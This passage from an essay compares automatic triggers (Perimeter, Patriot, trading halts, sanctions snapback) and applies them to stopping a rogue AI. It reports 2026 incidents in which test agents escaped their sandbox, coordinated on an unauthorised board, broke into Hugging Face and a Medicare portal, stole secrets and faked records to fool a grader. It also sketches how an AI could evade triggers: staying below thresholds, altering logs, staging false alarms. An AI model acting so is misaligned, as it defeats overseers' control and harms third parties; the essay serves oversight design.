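Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes Perimeter as automatic or semi-automatic, depending on its setting. Its trigger condition is hard to fake because it requires actual nuclear explosions, but by then it is too late to save the places under attack. Two men familiar with the system thought it was still useful because leaders who were certain of retaliation would feel less pressure to launch early in a crisis, according to a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

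A doubtful warning of the kind that might tempt such leaders came on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites indicated that a missile had taken off from a base in Montana, followed by four more. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space, but sunlight reflecting off clouds had looked like launches.

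According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. Only the radar was independent evidence about that night. He reasonably expected a massive attack, but an enemy who knew this could have exploited it by starting small. In an account held by the National Security Archive, he could relax only about 23 minutes later, after the missiles would have landed.

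A rule that launched Soviet missiles whenever the satellites reported an attack would have started a nuclear war on the night of the false alarm Petrov received. His own role may have been smaller than the title of NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* suggests, because the alerts also went automatically to the General Staff, and someone more senior would still have had to order a launch.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

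Crews who defend against short-range missiles have much less time than Petrov had. Iraq's Al Samoud missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, and its Al Hussein six to seven, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The American Patriot system, which shoots down such missiles, therefore has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

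John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Hawley calculates that friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of the engagements (*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, 2007).

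The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Its identification system, which answers coded radio queries to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed without the aircrew knowing. As the jet descended, Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) cites, among other causes, classification criteria based on missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had little information about the wider airspace. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its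 path changed.

American investigators concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). People can therefore follow rules made in advance and still kill the wrong people.

Commanders then added a human check, which also failed. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could review the target before anything fired. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he meant only to prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18.

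After this shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval first, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to shoot down.

These failures are evidence against full automation and against the easy remedy of having a person supervise it. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Petrov had several more minutes than the crew that shot down the Tornado, and he also had a separate radar and good reason to doubt his satellites.

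### Trading halts

Stock exchanges are a better test of automatic triggers than armies, because misfires don't kill anyone and trading data record what happened second by second.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with markets already falling, an investor started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices collapsed within minutes as buyers withdrew. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. By its figures, the contract reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

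The two federal regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010), also say the rebound began with the pause. They later concluded that a halt gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset, in a passage reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010). The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but one event can't prove it, since buyers might have returned anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought a five-second pause could be too short after major news. The pause also covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and a few briefly sold for a penny.

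The stock exchanges had circuit breakers of their own, which stop trading across the whole market after a large fall. They did not trip that day because the Dow Jones index fell just over 9% and the lowest threshold was 10%. The breakers had tripped only in October 1997. Many people thought those halts unnecessary, and the exchanges later raised the thresholds. The exchanges lowered the thresholds after the 2010 crash, and IEX (2020) recalls a consensus that a halt would have been better.

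Under the current rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, unless the fall comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. Falls of 7% triggered a halt four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | Index at close, compared with previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
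| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concludes that the March 2020 trading halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group consisted of exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, so it was judging a system its own members ran. A study by the exchanges' global trade body, summarised by DerivSource, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. But on three of the four days, the index closed lower than it was when trading stopped. The law firm Sidley (2020) describes slight rebounds followed by new falls. A pause can help when traders are reacting to each other's panic, but these traders were also reacting to a real pandemic.

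China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both thresholds were reached on 4 January, the first day. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening, and the fall reached 7% only a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell as a threshold approaches because they fear being locked in. The rule may therefore have caused some of the selling that triggered it. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which left little room for a recovery after the first halt. The lowest two thresholds in the United States are six points apart.

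### Sanctions, ozone and pandemic bonds

In international law, automatic triggers can save months or years. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions, known as "snapback". Any state in the agreement could start it by notifying the Security Council that another was seriously breaking its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. If that vote failed, the sanctions would return, so a veto would restore them instead of blocking them.

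France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. The sanctions returned on schedule on 27 September, New York time, without anyone needing to use a veto.

But the 30 days began only when a government chose to start them. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since April 2021, although the agreement allowed only 3.67%. The three governments waited more than four years, until a few weeks before their right to use the snapback expired. States also disputed who could trigger it. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and 13 of the other 14 Council members rejected its claim that it was still a participant. Russia, China and Iran deny that the 2025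 notice was valid, which weakens the sanctions in practice.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which tighten limits on ozone-damaging chemicals without new ratifications, have caused less dispute. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals. In 1990, members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996, a change that took effect ten months later. But HFCs, which had replaced many of the banned chemicals, were not on the treaty's list, so members had to agree on an amendment in 2016 to limit them. That amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

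The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a more exact trigger than either treaty, and it worked badly. The Bank sold $320 million of the bonds in 2017. Investors received high interest but would lose part of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions, which included lasting at least 12 weeks, killing at least 20 people in a second country, and still growing in cases. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid out nothing because too few people died in any other country.

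COVID-19 met the bonds' payout conditions in mid-April 2020, about 15 weeks after China reported the first cluster of cases. The US Congress had debated and passed the CARES Act three weeks earlier, so a legislature acted faster than an automatic trigger. The scheme paid about $196 million to 64 poor countries. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had criticised the bonds in *Nature* in 2019 for waiting until an outbreak was large. The strict conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks, but the delay harmed people in poor countries.

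### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fire when there is no threat, or stay silent when there is one, and moving the threshold usually reduces one error by increasing the other. The better choice depends on what each error costs. Suppose an alarm is real with probability p. Acting on a false alarm costs F, and failing to act on a real one costs M. It is better to act if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

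p > F / (F + M)

The MIT slides suggest that missing an Iraqi missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill 10, a crew should fire whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds about 1%. This helps explain why an army might choose automatic mode, though a death toll in the thousands would probably require a chemical or other unconventional warhead. A mistaken nuclear launch would kill at least as many people as failing to respond to a real attack, so the chance that the attack is real would have to exceed 50%. The threshold should be higher still, because launching does not save the cities under attack.

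When real threats are rare, p is often lower than people expect. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 friendly sorties in Iraq and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 500 for a missile, it would have produced 82 false alarms, about nine in ten of all its alarms. Patriot actually shot down only two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, but these still made up 18% of its engagements. The Board notes that there were millions of chances for error, because 60 batteries could each observe many of the flights.

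Adding a second sensor changes the rates of both false alarms and missed threats, but the effect depends on how the rule combines the two sensors' readings. Suppose each of two independent sensors gives a false alarm on one day in 100 and misses one real threat in ten.

| Rule for acting | False alarms per year | Threats missed | Threats missed if an adversary silences one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
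| The only sensor gives an alarm | 3.7 | 10% | 100% |
| Either of two sensors gives an alarm | 7.3 | 1% | 10% |
| Both sensors give an alarm | 0.04 | 19% | 100% |

Requiring both alarms to go off reduces false alarms to about one every 27 years, but an adversary then needs to silence only one sensor to go unnoticed. If either alarm is enough, silencing one sensor does much less damage, but an adversary that can set one off can cause a false alarm at any time.

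A hostile AI system might well want to stage a few damaging false alarms, wait for its overseers to disable the trigger, and only then make its real attempt. Overseers have withdrawn such measures before. For example, China's regulator suspended its circuit breaker after two bad days, and the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority after two mistaken shootdowns.

People can also reduce false alarms by waiting for better evidence, at the risk of acting too late. In Petrov's case, radar could have confirmed a real attack within minutes, before the missiles landed. Perimeter's designers chose evidence that appears only when missiles explode, and the pandemic bonds required 12 weeks of evidence before paying out.

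### Designing a trigger for AI

A good trigger needs a measurable condition, a trustworthy sensor, and a reversible action, and its false alarms must be tolerable. The American trading halts come closest to meeting all four requirements, but each requirement would be harder to meet in a trigger meant to stop a rogue AI system.

Loss of control has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike a 7% fall in share prices, which an exchange can calculate almost instantly. Overseers could measure substitutes, such as whether an AI system has copied itself to an unapproved machine or is using more computing power than its operators assigned to it. Each substitute would miss some cases, just as the pandemic bonds did not cover a deadly epidemic that stayed almost entirely in one country. An AI system that knew the threshold might also stay just below it. Even traders with no hostile intent changed their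 behaviour near China's published thresholds. Officials could keep a threshold secret, as Eisenhower did by letting only six or seven top commanders read his instructions. But outsiders could not then check whether the rule was sensible, and a capable AI system might find the secret on the officials' computers.

The sensor is probably the hardest part of an automatic trigger. Thousands of buyers and sellers produce the prices in a stock index, yet the MWCB Working Group recommended that a second organisation calculate the index independently, in case the main calculation failed. An AI system may run on the same computers that keep the logs its overseers read, and might be able to alter those logs. It could also distort a reading through its own behaviour, as the models that underperformed on tests did. Overseers could add measurements that software cannot easily change, such as a building's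 electricity use, metered from outside. These would be closer to Petrov's radar, but they would show only that the computers were busy, not what they were doing.

Overseers could also treat the loss of a sensor's signal as an alarm, as Perimeter's designers did with a break in communications. An AI system that cut off its monitors would then set off the trigger. But ordinary faults also interrupt signals, and a link that failed as often as the one between Washington and Hawaii did would set off the trigger every day. Perimeter's designers avoided this by also requiring signs of nuclear explosions. It is hard to think of a second sign of a rogue AI system that would be equally clear and still come before the point of no return.

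Reversible actions are easier to find. A 15-minute trading halt ends by itself. Eisenhower's instructions also allowed for reversal. The copy in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* tells the commander to warn crews on their way to retaliate that they may have to turn back. Missiles cannot be recalled in this way. For AI, engineers can restore a network connection after an hour, but they cannot restore destroyed chips. A market-wide halt stops every trader at once, but cutting off one data centre would leave any copies of the AI system elsewhere running, much as the five-second pause in futures left share trading open. It would also warn those copies that someone had noticed.

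The harm from a false alarm depends on how much people rely on the halted system. Stopping an experimental model for an hour does its developer little harm, but if hospitals and banks use the same model, the halt could itself become an emergency. The formula still seems to favour acting on weak evidence. If a missed loss of control would be 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary halt, it makes sense to act when p exceeds about 0.01%. But at that threshold, people would halt the system about 10,000 times for each real threat, and they would almost certainly disable the trigger long before a real threat came.

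Overseers could avoid some of this by matching the response to the strength of the evidence, much as American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes after smaller falls and close only after the largest. Weak evidence might trigger a few minutes of slower network access for an AI system, while shutting down a data centre would require much stronger evidence. Rehearsals would also help. American market operators test their halts four times a year, and the MWCB Working Group wanted important trading firms to join at least one of these tests annually. Even so, a fast adversary might succeed in the few minutes while the response was still mild.

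## How fast AI agents acted and institutions answered in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI models that can take actions such as running commands or opening web pages.) A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The records of both incidents are precise enough to compare how fast the agents acted with how fast people responded. Neither incident was a severe loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

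### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution and began looking for ways to cheat, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which assesses AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

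| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action of the attack |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents get internal data from a Hugging Face production server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a production server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Most of the agents stop running |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Remaining agents download private source code |
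| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action; Hugging Face locks the agents out that day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises the attackers as its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds over four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 of them on 11 July alone, or one every 11 seconds. At that rate, the agents would have taken about 320 actions before an engineer who needed an hour could respond, far fewer than the 3,600 in the earlier invented example. The true counts were probably higher, since investigators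 recovered only some of the actions. The agents had administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters less than 13 hours after their first command on a single server.

The agents also organised quickly. Their main message board, which OpenAI had not authorised, had 1,188 messages from 53 agents within three hours of the first post. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. On 11 July, after one agent showed that the attack could work, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. No agent needed the others' consent to start. This was a fast version of the cooperation that gives humans their advantage over other animals, though the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts.

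The agents were fast, but they made a basic mistake. Within hours they could produce the answers that the test required, but they believed that a grader would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days on a fast, well-coordinated effort to solve this problem, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could simply have submitted their answers. John Boyd would have called this mistake a failure of orientation.

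### Which stage took longest

AI agents were in Hugging Face's production systems from early on Saturday 11 July until the company locked them out on Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, detection took about two days, and the decision and lock-out together took less than a day. The company has since changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests it lost time over the weekend.

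Hugging Face acted before it knew who was responsible. When it disclosed the attack, the company knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they ran on. Attribution came on 20 July, nine days after the agents got in. If Hugging Face had waited for attribution before acting, its response would have taken almost four times as long.

Hugging Face was also lucky that most of the agents on the message board, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, a day and a half before the lock-out. Wijk and colleagues think some external process shut them down before they had finished. Hugging Face locked out only what remained of a much larger group, and nobody knows whether it could have locked out the whole group as quickly.

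OpenAI gives the times of its response in a technical report on the incident. The table measures OpenAI's response time from when the agents reached the internet.

| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 11 July, agents get internal data | 8 July, agents reach the internet |
| Detection | About 2 days | 11.5 days |
| Attribution | 9 days after the clock starts | Within 1.5 days of the alert |
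| Decision | Less than a day, including the lock-out | 5.6 hours from alert to first action |
| Execution | Included above | 6 more days to stop all training and use of the main model |

On this count, detection took longest at OpenAI. Its alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and even then it concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. The two companies had each been investigating half of the same incident, and it took one exchange between them to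 attribute the attack.

The first action came 5.6 hours after the alert, which is quick by human standards. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems and gave themselves a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. One agent also solved its assigned task three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. Shutting the model down then took days because it was running in many places. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

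### The warnings before July

There were earlier signs around 26 May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

By 4 July the agents were so active that they crashed the internal software repository they were using. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the repository offline, rebuilt it and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the first new run began at around 21:00 that day. Agents were on the internet again about three hours later, and the next afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that the earlier agents had used, but the new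 agents found others.

If the delay is measured from 27 June instead of 8 July, most of it falls in the decision stage rather than the detection stage. OpenAI had detected the activity and knew which run it came from, but 22 days passed before it began stopping ExploitGym for good. Better sensors would not have helped much, because the sensor worked and people dismissed its signal as unimportant.

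In defence of that judgement, AI models often cheat on tests, and a company that stopped every run in which one cheated would get little testing done. Nobody had seen agents in an evaluation attack another company on this scale, either. But the earlier rule for false alarms favours stopping. A false alarm would have delayed a test by a few days, while the missed warning let agents into another company's servers, so even a modest chance of serious trouble would have justified a halt. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July, although one of its teams had noticed such activity in May. The company now plans to decide in advance which behaviour staff must escalate and who may order a pause.

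### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, American time, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it gained access to both public and non-public files. The Australian government says the agent did not reach individual medical records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's side from emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

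| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's discovery | 18 June – 11 August | 54 |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email | 11 August – 10 September | 30 |
| From email to first reading | 10 – 11 September | 1 |
| From first reading to confirmation | 11 – 15 September | 4 |
| From confirmation to taking the portal offline | 15 September | 0 |

Detection again took longest. OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review old training incidents, and its records cover billions of runs. The second-longest step was passing the news from OpenAI, which knew about the breach, to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal and could close it. This step fits none of the four stages because the formula for response latency treats the responder as a single body. It took 30 days, far longer than all of the agency's own work. Jason Kwon,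 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, he called the response "not good enough" and said that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

When the agency received OpenAI's email, 84 of the 89 days between the breach and the portal's closure had passed, which is evidence against the common complaint that governments cause the delay. But the agency wasn't especially quick either. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody read the message for nearly 36 hours. A weekend then passed before staff began testing the claim. They took the portal offline the same day they confirmed it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach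 on 19 September, nine days after the email, and the first call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco took place three days later.

Agents as fast as those at Hugging Face could have done a lot in those five days. But the agency had reason not to hurry. OpenAI had told it that the agent no longer had access, and it rated the incident as low impact. As with the slow bills in Congress, these dates show how long officials took over something they did not consider urgent.

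### Companies, legislatures and states

Companies responded to these incidents fastest, legislatures more slowly, and agreements between states more slowly still than the first legislative steps.

| Who | Response | Time taken | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Begins stopping the evaluation | 5.6 hours | Its alert, 19 July |
| Hugging Face | Locks the agents out | 2.4 days | First access, 11 July |
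| Services Australia | Takes the portal offline | 5.6 days | OpenAI's email, 10 September |
| OpenAI | Stops training and using the model | 6 days | Its alert, 19 July |
| Australian parliament | Questions OpenAI at a hearing | 26 days | OpenAI's email, 10 September |
| US Congress | Receives a bill | Days | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July |
| United States and China | Announce an incident channel | 66 days | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July |

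OpenAI also slowed work that had not caused the attack, announcing on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, another agent in training got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had paused the remaining training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) connects the wider pause with that agent, which would mean OpenAI responded within five days. The Associated Press instead connects it with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, in which case the response was much slower.

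Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but it had not become law by mid-November, almost four months later. Australia's government launched a task force and a rapid review of its computer systems, but it does not expect to introduce an AI safety law until 2027. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government is also considering a requirement to report such breaches. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. The requirement would address the 30 days between discovery and notice, but not the 54 days before discovery.

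The United States announced the channel for AI incidents on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to a wider dialogue on AI. The 66 days before the announcement may be a poor measure of how fast the two governments can respond to an incident, because the summit probably determined the date of the announcement. The response will also not have taken effect until officials on both sides can use the channel. It could then shorten attribution, because when one country's agents turn up in another's networks, a quick exchange might establish what they are, as it did for OpenAI and Hugging Face.

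The companies in the table were switching off their own machines or defending their own networks, and they needed hardly anyone's consent. Legislatures were considering rules for future incidents, which is slower work, so the table is not evidence that companies are simply better at responding. The difference between companies and legislatures matters more if a company does not want to switch its model off. Both companies here wanted the agents stopped, so these incidents do not show how long it would take to make an unwilling developer act.

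### How a hostile system might differ

The timing of the attack on Hugging Face is better established than the timing of OpenAI's response. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all examined the attack, but only OpenAI supplied the dates of its own detection and decisions. OpenAI excluded its response from the investigators' remit and could redact non-public information from what they published, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and interview staff. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of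 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants the law to require such investigations for serious incidents.

The known incidents are also likely to have had the shorter delays. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for others. Like bills that never pass, incidents that nobody finds are left out of the average, which makes detection look faster than it is.

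OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice agents that were barely hiding from it. A system trying to escape human control would presumably try harder to hide. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found entries faked by agents in about 7% of the records they examined, but whenever they saw agents discuss such tampering, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not a person.

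OpenAI, however, was watching these agents less closely than its public products. It says that the safeguards on those products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, and it has since increased its monitoring of what agents in testing do and how they reason. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also blames inadequate monitoring for the delay. If they are right, much of the 11.5 days was due to weak monitoring, which a company can fix, and a similar attack might now set off an alarm within hours. But OpenAI has an interest in saying this, and it reports that another agent got past its internet restrictions in September.

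The agents also resisted little once Hugging Face acted. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one decided to wait until the service recovered. Another posted on the message board that its line of attack had stopped working. A system determined to keep its access would probably have prepared other ways back in before anyone noticed it, so locking it out once might not have been enough. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

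## Forecasts of the time between warning and irreversibility

The agents at Hugging Face never came near a point of no return, so that incident does not show how long institutions might have to respond. Forecasters have to rely on arguments about how fast AI could improve beyond human level and scenarios that follow one possible sequence of events in detail.

### How long a takeoff might last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length and asked what people could do during each.

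| Takeoff | Length | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days | Little more than carry out plans made beforehand |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions, with little time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Debate, try several approaches and set up new institutions |

Bostrom thought that in a fast takeoff people might lose before anyone noticed anything unusual. He would call a six-month takeoff moderate, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it fast, because they class a takeoff of months as fast and one of years as slow. Six months would be long enough to pass any of the emergency laws of 2001 to 2025, but much too short to pass the EU AI Act.

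Bostrom explains the length of a takeoff with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimisation power to grow once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money. It would grow faster still after the "crossover", when most of the improvement comes from the system itself. Recalcitrance might fall, for example if developers found the one key insight they still lacked. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, but does not rule out a slow one.

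The result depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose a system is past the crossover, so the effort going into it is proportional to its own ability, and its ability first doubles in 12 months. The table shows how many months each doubling takes under three invented assumptions about recalcitrance.

| As ability grows, recalcitrance | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
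| Falls in proportion | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Stays the same | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Rises in proportion | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 180 |

All three systems have the same ability after the first year, but a sixteenfold improvement takes less than two years in the top row and 15 years in the bottom row. In the top row, an observer who waited for the second doubling as confirmation would have only four and a half months before the fourth doubling.

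The formula is true by definition, so any disagreement is about what happens to its two terms. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, doubts that growth would be explosive before the crossover, or that the crossover is close. The notes give the example of a company that makes its own search engine 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. AI companies now use their own models for much of their programming, so their feedback is stronger. The notes also point out that government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, while the trends in several measures of progress in the field hardly changed. More money and attention may therefore not speed up research as much as Bostrom assumes.

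### When it becomes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that even a long takeoff could leave little time to respond. He thinks people trying to reduce the risk should care about the day they can no longer do so, which may come years before any AI holds political power.

He gives three examples. A company might safely contain a superhuman AI without knowing how to give it the right goals, while competitors are about to build and release their own and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. Weaker AI systems might earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that governments never take the risk seriously.

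In the last two examples, people still have the technical means to stop AI but can no longer agree to use them. That loss of agreement seems easier to reverse than a loss of the means themselves. Voters and politicians do change their minds after a shock, as members of Congress did within days in September 2001. Kokotajlo could answer that the shock might come too late, or that persuasion tools might control how people interpret it. He also accepts that influence may disappear gradually over several years, in which case no single date marks the point of no return.

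The date of irreversibility also depends on which responses people have available. Shutting down one data centre will not stop an AI system that has copied itself to a hundred others, but a tested plan for shutting down all of them might. People can therefore lengthen the response window by preparing stronger responses, in addition to preparing to respond faster.

### *AI 2027*, month by month

Kokotajlo later led the best-known attempt to put dates on such a sequence, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models do more and more of its research. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is a few months behind. The scenario has two endings, and the table shows the worse one, the "race" ending.

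| 2027 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenBrain's safety team finds that its model, Agent-2, might be able to escape, copy itself and evade detection | The company keeps the model in-house; a few dozen officials know what it can do |
| February | Officials see a demonstration; Chinese spies then steal the model | The president puts off major action but tightens security |
| May | The president sees an early version of Agent-3, and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably near | Further security measures; allies hear nothing |
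| July | Outside testers find that a smaller model could help amateurs design a biological weapon | OpenBrain releases the model, relying on its safeguards |
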